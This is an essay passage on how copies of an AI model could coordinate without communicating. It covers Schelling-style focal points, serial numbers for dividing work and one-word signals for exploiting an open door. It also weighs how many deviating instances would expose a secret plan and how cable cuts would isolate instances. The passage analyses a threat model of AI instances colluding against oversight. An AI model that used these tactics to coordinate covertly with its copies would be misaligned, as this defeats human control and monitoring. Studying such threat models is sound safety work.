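Identical copies may need very little communication to act together. Two instances with the same weights and the same input text will usually reach similar conclusions, so each can predict what the other will do by considering what it would do itself. For example, if one decides to wait until a certain date, it can expect the other to do the same.

People can, to some extent, coordinate without communicating. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two couldn't arrange it. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central, and nearly all chose noon. Copies of one model should be much better at this than strangers are.

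Dividing up work is harder, because identical copies tend to choose the same job. Even if 100 copies each pick one of 100 tasks at random, they will cover only about 63. The copies need something that distinguishes them, such as a serial number, so that copy 12 takes task 12. Once every copy knows its number, they can follow a rule like this without exchanging messages.

The main objection is that real instances work from different text. Each has its own instructions, conversation and tool results, and models usually generate words partly at random. A copy might correctly predict what another would do if a guard left a door open, but it would need a message to learn whether the door is open. That message can be short, because copies that think alike don't have to explain or argue for a plan, and a single agreed word might be enough.

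How much these differences matter depends on the plan. If 99% of instances independently reach the same conclusion, a plan that needs only a large majority works, but in a population of 10,000, the other 100 might give away a plan that needs secrecy. Even with 1,000 instances, the chance that none deviates is only 0.004%. Experiments with current agents offer some support for the objection. All ten of Destefanis and Aste's eight-agent teams failed to agree on a rounding rule, although the agents could talk to each other.

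### Depending on other people's cables

A spread-out population that has to communicate depends on equipment it doesn't control. Groups of telecom companies own many undersea cables, and anchors and fishing gear regularly damage these cables. A government could also have a link cut on purpose.

In February 2024, several cables in the Red Sea broke, probably because a sinking cargo ship dragged its anchor across them after an attack by Yemen's Houthi movement. The Hong Kong telecom company HGC Global Communications estimated that the breaks affected a quarter of the traffic between Asia and Europe. Operators moved traffic to other cables, some of which take much longer routes. Repairs took months, partly because of the conflict in Yemen.

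A detour of 10,000 kilometers would slow an exchange of text messages between instances by only about 1%. Replicas that exchange weight changes would be slowed more, because the remaining cables carry everyone's traffic and each user gets less bandwidth. There are usually more routes on land. If any one link failed in Epoch AI's proposed ring of 23 sites, all the sites would still be connected, because traffic could go the other way around.

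A place with a single cable can lose nearly all of its connectivity when that cable breaks. After a volcanic eruption broke Tonga's only international cable in January 2022, the country relied on limited satellite links for about five weeks. Instances at a site cut off like this would still have their weights and could keep working, but they would have to choose between waiting for the others and acting on old information, as the CAP theorem describes. The longer the break lasted, the less reliably copies elsewhere could predict what the isolated instances would do.
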